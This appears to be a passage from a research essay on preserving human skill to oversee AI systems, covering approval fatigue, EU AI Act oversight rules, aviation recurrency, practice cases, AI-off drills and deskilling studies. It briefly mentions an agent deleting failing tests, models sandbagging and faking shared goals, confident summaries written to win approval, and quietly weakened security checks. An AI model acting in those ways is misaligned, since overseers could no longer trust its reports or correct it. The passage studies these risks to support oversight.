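A second AI could do the same job, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. So the person has to keep knowledge that the AI lacks, which working with AI may erode. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, which found that people working with AI can lose their unique knowledge without noticing and become "borgs". Someone who has learned to judge cases as the AI does could stay 85% accurate but catch hardly any of its errors.

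Being accountable takes less skill, and the amount depends on what the person answers for. A hospital's medical director answers for many operations she could not perform, by choosing surgeons and watching their results. She could answer for an AI in the same way. But a doctor who signs an individual diagnosis needs to know enough to disagree with it. European data protection law applies a similar standard to decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, so a token review is not enough. The reviewer can be less accurate than the AI but must be able to give their own reasons.

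People may also want authority over a system because its aims could be wrong. An agent told to make all the tests pass might delete the tests that fail. Comparing accuracy misses this problem, because the agent did well by the measure it was given. This reason for keeping authority doesn't weaken as the AI improves, since a more capable system with the wrong aim can do more damage. Tomašev and colleagues note that models in controlled experiments have underperformed on purpose and pretended to share their developers' goals.

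Deciding what a system must never do takes little technical skill. The skill needed to notice a violation depends on the violation. Anyone can see that an agent has emptied a bank account, but it may take an expert to see that an agent has quietly weakened a security check. The skill needed also depends on the rules for stopping the system. If the system can halt safely and a false alarm causes only an hour's delay, a person may stop it on a vague suspicion. Someone who has to prove a fault before stopping it needs far more skill.

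### Agents that ask for approval

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. They begin to approve requests without looking closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also stop doing the underlying work and lose the skill to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

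The workload part of this argument is plausible. An Anthropic engineer imagined one day taking responsibility for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". If each of 100 agents asked for approval ten times a day, reviewing the requests at one minute each would take a person almost 17 hours.

The best argument against Mitchell and colleagues is that delegation causes the loss of skill, rather than oversight. A programmer who hands all coding to an agent loses practice whether or not they supervise it. Reviewing the agent's code at least keeps them reading code, so oversight may slow the loss. Overseeing does cause fatigue, but that should pass with rest.

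An organisation can also require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. A person who knows that customers still use the database can refuse the deletion without knowing how to write the agent's code. Automated checks can cover much of the rest. On this view, people will learn to supervise agents as they learned to judge search results, and will need only part of the old skill.

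Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They agree that better tools are necessary but think they are not enough, and the interface that raised confidence without raising accuracy is evidence for this. They also argue that better-aligned AI would not make oversight unnecessary, because developers align models partly with human ratings, and tired or deskilled raters would give worse ratings.

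There is good evidence that people approve work they have not properly examined. The evidence that months of overseeing agents cause a lasting loss of skill is much weaker, since Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on studies of people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. Asking for fewer approvals is probably the right response to fatigue, but it makes each request less familiar. A person who has to approve one irreversible action a month is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, whose alarm rarely sounds.

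### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some biometric identification systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

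These provisions cover checking a system and stopping it. Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to do the task themselves, although someone who reverses a diagnosis needs some basis for a different one. It mentions competence only for remote biometric identification, where two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. For other high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

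Neither requirement applies yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by Annex I. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also rewrote the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Because the duty covers only knowledge of AI, it would not keep a radiologist in practice at reading mammograms.

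The World Economic Forum article proposes that the law should require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Article 26 might already imply something like this, since it says overseers must "have" the necessary competence, which could mean for as long as they hold the job. But it doesn't require a test or say how often competence should be checked. If Article 26 requires competence only at appointment, a hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist in 2028 and never have to check whether she could still overrule the AI in 2035.

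## Keeping a working fallback

Aviation already has the kind of repeated check that the EU's AI Act may not require. Under the US regulation *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR), an airline pilot can serve on a flight only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls behind must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

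A hospital could adopt a similar rule for radiologists who read deferred scans but would have to choose carefully what to count. The US rule counts landings but sets no minimum for how much of the flight the pilot must fly by hand. The 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested flew often enough, but still navigated badly without the flight computer. Similarly, a radiologist could meet a quota of 500 scans a quarter by reading scans that an AI had already marked, and get little practice reading without help.

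### What airlines require and recommend

US airlines must also train pilots in a simulator for unusual situations. Those listed in eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* include flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of flight 447 faced. In the UK, a pilot's proficiency check is valid for six months, according to the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*.

These exercises may do little to prepare pilots for problems they have not seen before. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding guide from the US aviation regulator, warns that many required exercises are "well-known and repetitive" and may not measure pilots' underlying skill. Aviation Week's *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable* describes a simulator study of 18 Boeing 747 pilots that suggested regular training was not teaching pilots to handle unexpected but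 realistic problems.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, ten pilots practised handling control problems in unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios, while a control group had more predictable training. The varied training carried over better to an unexpected situation, although the groups did not differ significantly on the control tests. The experiment was small, but it suggests that organisations should vary people's practice as well as require enough of it.

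The FAA also wants pilots to practise on ordinary flights, since most of them fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. It encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition. Airlines have no official figure for how much practice is enough, and the guide advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

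European guidance is more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), recommends hand-flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but advises airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could compare pilots at these airlines to find out whether hand-flying policies preserve skill, if they accounted for differences in experience and training.

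People may not practise much even when policy allows it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the 23 airlines surveyed admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents said that pilots avoid hand-flying because flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations, and that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. A hospital could create the same problem by counting a radiologist's practice errors against her in an annual review.

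In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) proposes hand-flying sessions in a simulator every three months, along with practice on ordinary flights and individual feedback. Airlines would have to pay for simulator time and take pilots off the flying schedule. Leonidov acknowledges that the programme has not yet been tested in a trial. Aviation shows that an industry can make practice compulsory, but it offers much less evidence on how much practice is needed to preserve each skill.

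### Cases reserved for practice

A deferral system can give people practice without a simulator by handing them some cases that the AI would normally decide. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately accepting this small inefficiency to maintain people's skills. They did not test the idea, but the immediate loss of efficiency is easy to calculate.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and sends 50 routine ones to a person for practice. The AI would get 97% of them right and the person gets 90% right, so the practice causes 3.5 extra errors (7% of 50). If the same person also decides 200 deferred cases, the practice prevents as many errors as it causes when it keeps their accuracy on those cases 1.75 percentage points higher than it would be without practice. If the system defers only 20 cases, the gain would have to be 17.5 points. An organisation that defers so few cases would need another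 reason to keep up the practice, such as having someone who can take over when the AI is out of service.

The cost also depends on who practises and on which cases, as these invented figures show.

| Practice on 50 cases | AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides routine cases | 97% | 90% | 3.5 |
| Expert decides cases the AI was only just confident enough to keep | 88% | 86% | 1 |
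| Trainee decides routine cases | 97% | 75% | 11 |
| Anyone answers first, but the AI's answer stands | 97% | Any | 0 |

Cases near the AI's threshold can be handed to humans with less loss of accuracy, and they resemble the ones the system already defers. But if radiologists need to see healthy scans to recognise unhealthy ones, some of their practice should still come from routine cases.

In the last arrangement, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the AI's answer decides the case. This takes extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy. At two minutes a case, 50 cases take an hour and 40 minutes. In medicine it is also easier to defend, because no patient gets a worse decision so that a doctor can maintain a skill. The AI's answer gives the person immediate feedback, although it will be wrong in one or two of the 50 cases. Someone else could check the cases where the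 two disagree, which might also catch some of the AI's errors.

People may not try as hard on practice cases if they know their answers won't count. The system could mix practice cases with deferred ones and not reveal which are which until the person has answered. It could also include old cases with known outcomes, which would give more reliable feedback and could serve as hidden tests.

People who approve an agent's actions could practise on the requests they already review. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring them to explain each judgement in detail or describe how the action might fail. This would take longer than clicking "yes", so asking for it on every request could worsen approval fatigue.

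### Work that develops junior staff

Practice causes more errors when trainees do it, as the 11 extra errors in the table show. Trainees also need practice more, because a deferral rule that maximises present accuracy will seldom defer to them. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving juniors tasks slightly beyond their ability, which would make staff development a separate goal of the system. The AI could do part of a task or supply an outline, then withdraw this help as the person improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work.

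The experiment in Turkish schools gives this idea some support, because hints harmed learning less than full answers did. But the experiment was short, and radiologists train for years. It also doesn't show that software can judge what a trainee is ready for. A system that underestimated a trainee could keep giving them work they had already mastered.

A senior colleague could check the trainee's answers before they affected anyone. This would prevent most of the harm from the trainee's errors. It would take up senior staff time, but checking would also give the senior some practice. The employer might still hesitate to pay for it, because the benefit comes years later and the trainee may have moved to a competitor by then.

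### Training for takeovers

A person who takes over a process that is already running also has to catch up with it, and extra practice at the task itself may not teach them how. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in training drivers to take over from automation. The 48 participants had held a licence for less than a year and were divided into three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to use the automation. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then practised taking over four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy.

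Everyone then rode in a simulated Level 3 car while doing arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. Four times, the car gave them six or ten seconds' notice to take over before roadworks or dense fog. Both groups that had the lessons took over about 0.8 seconds faster than the group with basic instruction. Drivers who also practised were no faster than those who only had the lessons, but they found the takeovers less demanding and looked more at their mirrors and the roadside beforehand.

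The lessons included no practice, so they may have worked by making drivers more willing to respond quickly. This doesn't rule out rehearsal also improving speed, because every participant had already taken over once in a practice drive before the training. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers are faster at their second takeover, so the basic group may already have had much of the benefit of rehearsal.

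Wang and colleagues tested people immediately after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the gain would last until a takeover a year later. It also covers only readiness to take over, not recovery of a lost skill, and a driver who looks up promptly may still not know how to drive in fog.

### Fewer specialists who see more cases

An organisation can also give each person more practice by dividing the deferred cases among fewer people. Suppose a screening service's AI defers 200 scans a week. Ten radiologists would each read 20 of them, while four would each read 50. The extra practice doesn't require anyone to make more errors, and the service saves six salaries.

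This leaves the service with less reserve capacity. If each radiologist can read at most 100 scans a week, ten can handle all 1,000 when the AI is out of service, but four can handle only 400. A one-week outage would leave 600 scans unread. Once the AI was working again, the four could read 200 extra scans a week and clear the backlog in three weeks. If one of them were off sick throughout, it would take six weeks.

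A service could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping all ten radiologists and rotating the deferred scans among them, four at a time. If each turn lasted a month, each radiologist would do other work for about six weeks between turns. That is short compared with the months that people in Tatel and Ackerman's meta-analysis took to lose half their gains. The service would keep its reserve but would no longer save on salaries.

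A deferral rule can concentrate cases on a few experts even if nobody plans it. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert were better than everyone else, including the AI, a system without workload limits would send that expert every case. Their method predicts how likely each expert is to be right and assigns a batch of cases within each person's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. An organisation could also set a minimum workload for each person, so that the less accurate experts stay in practice.

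### Fallbacks that need no practised expert

Some systems don't need a skilled person in an emergency because they can stop safely. A Level 4 car, for instance, can pull over without the driver's help. Chemical plants have shutdown systems, independent of any AI, that respond to dangerous pressure, temperature or gas readings and can make a unit safe within seconds or tens of seconds.

A system can stop safely only if nothing bad happens while it waits. An aircraft in mid-flight can't stop safely, and neither can a surgical robot halfway through an operation. Even a car may have nowhere safe to stop if it fails in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. An AI agent can usually pause, but it may leave a job half done, such as a transfer in which the money has left one account but not reached the other. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents save their progress regularly so that someone else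 can resume the work. Restarting can also be difficult, and in a chemical plant it can take considerable skill.

Delay can serve as a fallback when cases are not urgent. A screening service can hold its mammograms for a few days while engineers repair the AI, but a hospital cannot hold the brain scan of a patient having a stroke. Delay is also more useful for an outage than for deferral, because a mammogram that the AI defers will still need a human reader after the wait.

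A second AI could decide that case or take over immediately during an outage. How much protection it adds depends on whether the two systems fail together. If each is out of service 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each system's outages come from a shared cause, such as the same cloud provider, that rises to nearly ten hours. Errors can have shared causes too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. The airspeed probes on flight 447 also failed together from a shared cause.

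If developers train an AI to leave some cases to human experts, it may be a particularly bad substitute when those experts are away. Alves and colleagues avoid this problem by training their AI separately, on all cases.

### Proving that people can run a plant without AI

An organisation that still depends on people can find out whether its fallback works by switching the AI off. One proposal would require chemical plants to show that their operators can run a unit without AI for 72 hours while staying within agreed limits. Regulators could require plants to pass this test before AI is allowed to run the unit, and to repeat it afterwards. AI mostly advises operators in such plants today, but in one field test by Yokogawa and JSR, it controlled part of a plant for 35 days.

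The proposal sets out when operators must switch the AI off, for example when its sensor data are corrupted or it makes the process swing back and forth. The console operator could do this without an AI team's approval. The plant would measure how long people take to stabilise the unit by hand, with a target such as 30 minutes, and how many of its staff have done a drill. After the AI was switched back on, it would at first only advise while people kept running the unit.

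The obvious objection is cost. An annual 72-hour drill would take up 0.8% of the year, so even if output fell by a tenth during the drill, the plant would lose less than 0.1% of its yearly production. Training and extra staff could cost much more. If the operators are as unprepared as the drill's supporters fear, it could also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Plants could begin in a simulator or by talking through an imagined failure, though neither would fully test whether people can control the real unit. No one has yet worked out whether the benefits justify the expense and risk, and the answer probably differs between a chemical plant and a hospital.

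Drills can also become routine. If everyone knows the date and the fault, managers can put their best crew on duty, and the crew can rehearse that one fault. The plant would have the same problem as airlines with their familiar simulator exercises. To avoid this, the plant could vary the fault and choose the shift at random, keeping the most dangerous surprise faults for the simulator. It should also record who took part, because operators who ran the unit by hand for years before the AI arrived may pass easily even if colleagues who have never worked without it would fail.

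## Measuring human-AI systems over months and years

Operators who pass a drill in running a chemical plant without AI this week may still be getting worse at it, and may fail the same drill next year. To notice a decline early, an organisation has to measure the same things repeatedly, starting before it introduces the AI.

### Four measures of performance

Suppose a hospital uses the system from the 1,000-case example, in which the AI decides 800 cases and a radiologist decides 200. These invented figures show how its results might change over three years.

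| Measure | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy over all cases | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Human accuracy on deferred cases | 85% | 80% |
| Unaided accuracy on ordinary cases | 93% | 86% |
| Accuracy in the first hours after losing the AI | 91% | 78% |

Joint accuracy has risen slightly because the AI now gets 98.5% of its own 800 cases right instead of 97%. That adds 12 correct answers, while the radiologist now gets ten fewer of the deferred cases right.

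A fall in joint accuracy means patients are getting worse decisions overall. Comparing radiologists' accuracy with the AI's on deferred cases shows whether deferral still helps. Radiologists' unaided accuracy on ordinary cases shows whether they could still do the work the AI has taken over. It can fall even if their accuracy on deferred cases doesn't, because they keep practising on deferred cases and rarely see the others.

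The last measure is performance during sudden outages, like the Cloudflare failure that disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025 (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). A radiologist may do well in a quiet, announced test without AI and still struggle when the AI stops in the middle of a morning, because the outage surprises her, her routines depend on the AI, and she has more scans to read. A team used to reading 62% of scans, as in the Dutch system, would have 61% more to read.

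If her accuracy recovers within a day or two, the cause was probably surprise or habit. If it stays low for weeks, she has more likely lost skill. People also relearn during testing, and *Procedural skill retention and decay* calls for separating retained skill from relearning. The hospital should therefore score the first hours separately instead of averaging over the whole outage.

People can do worse after losing an AI even if using it didn't make them any less skilled, as *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out. A radiologist who is right 92% of the time with AI and 80% without it may only have lost a useful tool. To show deskilling, researchers need to know how well she would have done if she had never used it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define a "skilling effect" as how well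 people do without AI after using it, minus how well they would have done had they never used it. A negative effect means that using AI made them worse at working without it, and a positive effect means that it taught them something.

Short studies have found effects in both directions. According to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people's performance dropped sharply when they lost an AI assistant after only 10 to 15 minutes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a follow-up without AI showed no harm, and modest gains for less educated participants. A loss that appears after 15 minutes can hardly come from lack of practice, so these results are weak evidence of how well people can serve as a fallback after several years.

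### When a lower score does not mean lost skill

Human accuracy on deferred cases can fall because the AI has improved. Suppose an AI defers 100 moderately difficult scans to a radiologist, who gets 90% right, and 100 very difficult ones, of which she gets 70% right. Her accuracy on deferred cases is 80%. If the AI improves and handles the moderately difficult scans itself, it defers only the very difficult ones. Her accuracy on deferred cases then drops to 70%, although she reads every scan as well as before.

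The hospital can tell this apart from lost skill by also giving her a fixed set of reference cases with known answers, half moderately difficult and half very difficult.

| Situation | Accuracy on deferred cases | Accuracy on reference cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 80% |
| The AI improves and the radiologist stays the same | 70% | 80% |
| The AI stays the same and the radiologist gets ten points worse | 70% | 70% |

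British breast screening has such a set, called PERFORMS. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how the organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists choose 60 challenging cases for each round, with far more cancers than in ordinary screening. It also evaluates AI on these sets, so a hospital could compare its radiologists and its AI on the same scans.

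Scores on the test are also somewhat related to performance in everyday work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who did well at finding cancers in real life had significantly higher test scores than those who did badly at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women.

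Testing can change the skill it is supposed to measure, though. In 2021 the organisers of PERFORMS offered an extra set of cases designed to help readers recognise harmless features that do not need further tests. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, found that the 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after this set had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. That is good for patients, but a hospital that tests its radiologists every month may find no deskilling because the tests keep them in practice, and its result would not apply to a hospital that never tests. One solution is to test some radiologists every quarter and others only once a year, then compare the two groups at the annual test.

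Staff turnover can lower a team's average without anyone losing skill. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reports that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in a PERFORMS set, compared with 86% for 726 more experienced readers. At those rates, replacing three experienced members of a ten-person team with newcomers would lower its average by about four points. To measure deskilling, a hospital has to follow the same people over time. To measure never-skilling, it has to compare readers who trained with AI for two years to earlier readers who trained without it for two years. It therefore needs to save newcomers' results from before the AI arrived.

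AI can affect which workers stay. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of customer-support workers, estimates that access to an AI assistant lowered workers' monthly chance of leaving by 8.6 percentage points, mainly among newer staff. The paper says the estimate may be too high, because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

The mix of patients can also change during a study. Among the less experienced doctors' patients in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the share who came because of symptoms rose from 52% in the first phase to 63% in the last, while the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Pedersen and colleagues found polyps in 33% of the patients with symptoms but only 19% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. Replacing 11% of all patients, from the second group to the first, would therefore raise the detection rate by about 1.5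 percentage points with no change in the doctors. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences if they were recorded. The Polish researchers compared autumn with winter and did not know how long doctors had spent inspecting each bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. Time per case is easy to record and helps show whether people have lost skill or are only hurrying.

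### Study designs

A hospital that wants to know whether AI caused a decline also needs a comparison with people who did not use AI or had not yet used it. The main study designs differ in how they provide this comparison.

| Design | What it can identify | Main weakness | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | A change in unaided performance after the AI arrives | Anything else that changed at the same time could be the cause | Low, but some later cases must go without AI |
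| Withdrawal (before, during and after) | A loss that lasts once the AI is gone | People gain experience during the study, and a temporary loss may disappear before anyone measures it | Later patients lose a tool that may help them |
| Crossover (two groups take turns with the AI) | The effect of past AI use, if both groups take an unaided test when they swap | After the swap, everyone has used AI | Half the staff work without AI at any time |
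| Staggered rollout across sites | The effect of AI separately from seasons and general trends | The comparison ends when the last site gets AI | Low if some sites would have to wait anyway |
| Randomised AI-free periods | Unaided performance while people are still using AI | The periods give people practice, and show no loss without a baseline or a group that never used AI | Patients in those periods go without AI |

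Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials to follow up their before-and-after study. Researchers normally leave a gap between the two halves of a crossover trial so that the effects of the first treatment can wear off, but here they want to measure the lasting effect. They should test both groups without AI on the day of the swap, when one group has used AI for months and the other hasn't used it at all.

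A staggered rollout can work in the same way. If workers at all the sites take an unaided test on the same date, researchers can compare sites that have had AI for a year, for six months and not at all. The study must last long enough for people's habits to settle. In *Generative AI at Work*, experienced workers at first followed the AI's suggestions less often than new workers did (30% against 37%), and the two groups' rates converged only after five months.

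Wang and Baiocchi combine several of these ideas in what they call a stepped double wedge. They randomly assign people to always have AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. At each point, researchers can estimate the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who have never had it. Because both groups work without AI in the same month, a change of season affects them equally.

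Researchers more often decide at random, for each case, whether to show the AI's advice. Every participant then practices both with and without AI, so the trial cannot show what constant use would do. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design can also give a wrong estimate of AI's benefit. Suppose constant use would make people 20 percentage points more likely to follow an AI that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions. This would raise their accuracy by 16 points. If the trial shows the advice in only half the cases, people's trust in the AI grows only half as much, and the trial underestimates the benefit by eight points. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

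But the double wedge needs many participants. In the simulations of growing trust, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the AI's overall benefit more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past use had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak. Colleagues in the same department also influence each other, so researchers may have to randomise whole hospitals. Keeping one group without AI throughout becomes harder to justify once the AI has proved useful, so a health service that wants this comparison should plan it before the rollout.

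In mammography, a hospital can avoid most of the harm from AI-free periods if the AI still reads every scan without showing the radiologist its findings, and a colleague settles any disagreement between the two before the woman gets her result. In colonoscopy this check would come too late, because a patient with a missed polyp would need a second procedure.

### Hidden test cases

People may perform better when they know they are being tested. Airports have dealt with this for years through threat image projection, which occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of passengers' bags as a screener inspects them. When the screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

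Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. They also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the projected-threat score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

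Judging an individual screener takes more images than comparing groups. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before an employer acts on one person's score. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

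Projected threats also share some problems with reference cases. The average score rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. The scores were also higher than in the covert tests, where screeners found 79% of the items, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably miss more than a tenth of real ones.

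A hospital that uses old scans as hidden tests should include healthy scans as well as cancers so that it can measure false alarms, which the airport's data did not show. Too many hidden cancers would distort the result. If a radiologist read 3,100 deferred scans a year and the hospital added 100 with cancer, she would see more than four times as many cancers as usual and might start recalling more women. People who approve an AI agent's actions could be tested in a similar way, with an occasional harmful request that the system blocks even if they approve it.

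Comparing results on hidden cases with results on an announced test of similar difficulty can help explain a decline. A radiologist who does well on the announced test but badly on the hidden cases can still read scans but has become less careful. If she does badly on both, she probably needs training.

Some regulators already require people who inspect images to take tests like these. All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, which releases a test set twice a year. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold on projected threat images. Both rules apply to particular jobs, whether or not the work involves AI. The EU's AI Act requires no comparable test for people who oversee high-risk AI systems.

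### How many cases a study needs

Small studies can easily miss a real decline. For comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases needed in each period is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives a study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting the fall in the Polish clinics, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 820 colonoscopies per period. The Polish study had 795 and 648, so its power was about 75%. Detecting a fall half as large, from 28.4% to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 per period.

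The formula gives about 1,370 colonoscopies per period for a change from 30% to 35%. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 per phase in each of two groups of doctors, which is enough only if both groups are analyzed together. They later increased the total, but still had fewer than 1,100 per phase among experienced doctors and 476 in the last phase among the others.

These numbers were calculated as if every case were independent, but each doctor handles many cases, so the cases are clustered. If the same doctors take part in both periods, stable differences between them largely cancel out, but some doctors may decline more than others. Suppose the average fall is three points, with a standard deviation of five points across doctors. With 19 doctors, as in Poland, 3,400 cases per period would give only about a 48% chance of detecting the fall. Reaching 80% would take at least 22 doctors,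 even with unlimited cases. A study of a few doctors can therefore show what happened to them, but it is much weaker evidence about doctors in general.

Deskilling is even harder to detect when the outcome is rare. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75% in the share of cancers a radiologist finds takes about 250 cancers per period. At the Dutch rate of 8.6 cancers per thousand deferred scans, that is about 29,000 scans, so a radiologist who reads 3,100 a year would need more than nine years to complete one period. A hospital that relies on routine scans to detect deskilling will therefore usually find out far too late, which is the main reason to use test sets with extra cancers.

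### A monitoring plan

A screening service with ten radiologists could combine these measurements as follows.

| When | What the service measures |
|---|---|
| In the six months before deployment | Each radiologist's unaided accuracy on reference cases, and the AI's silent answers on all cases |
| Continuously | Joint performance, the AI's silent answers on deferred cases, and the time people spend on each case |
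| Every three months | Each radiologist's answers on 25 hidden cases that resemble deferred ones |
| Twice a year | Unaided accuracy on a set of ordinary cases |
| Once a year | Performance during an unannounced half-day without AI, with a silent AI check before any results go out |
| After every AI update | The AI's accuracy on the hidden cases |

People who stop practising lose half their gains in accuracy in about six months, twice the three-month interval between tests. Radiologists who still read the scans the AI defers should decline more slowly, so the service could test less often if the first year shows little change. It should report newcomers' results separately and, if possible, keep one site without AI for comparison.

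The threshold for action should be above the break-even accuracy, to allow for chance and for further decline before the next test. Suppose the AI gets 70% of the hidden cases right and the radiologists start at 85%. Ten people reading 25 cases each give 250 answers, with a margin of error of about five points. If skill could fall another five points in three months, the service should act when the team's average drops to 80%.

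With this threshold, a team that stayed at 85% would trigger a false alarm in 1% to 2% of quarters. A team that had fallen to 75% would trigger the alarm about 97% of the time. One person's accuracy over 25 answers has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the service shouldn't judge individuals on a single quarter. It should also track missed cancers and false positives separately, since accuracy can stay the same while the mix of errors becomes more harmful.

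If the average falls below the threshold, the service should protect patients by having a second radiologist read the deferred scans. Deferring fewer cases instead would give radiologists less practice. The service should then use the announced tests, the time spent per case and each radiologist's results to find the cause. Tired or hurried radiologists need a lighter load, careless ones need feedback on what they missed, and those who have lost skill need practice on cases with known answers. Three months later, the service should test everyone again on new cases.

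An AI update can also trigger an alarm, even if the radiologists have not become worse. If the new AI gets 80% of the hidden cases right, the same calculation puts the threshold at 90%, which the radiologists did not reach even at the start. Their 85% is still five points better than the AI, so the service has to decide whether that gain is worth their time.

If the team does not recover, and the AI is more accurate on the deferred cases, the service may let the AI decide them. It then needs another fallback for outages, such as delaying the scans or sending them to another hospital. The break-even accuracy can't be used to judge that fallback, because during an outage there is no AI to compare it with. The service should set a minimum standard in advance, such as the detection and recall rates its radiologists achieved before it adopted the AI.
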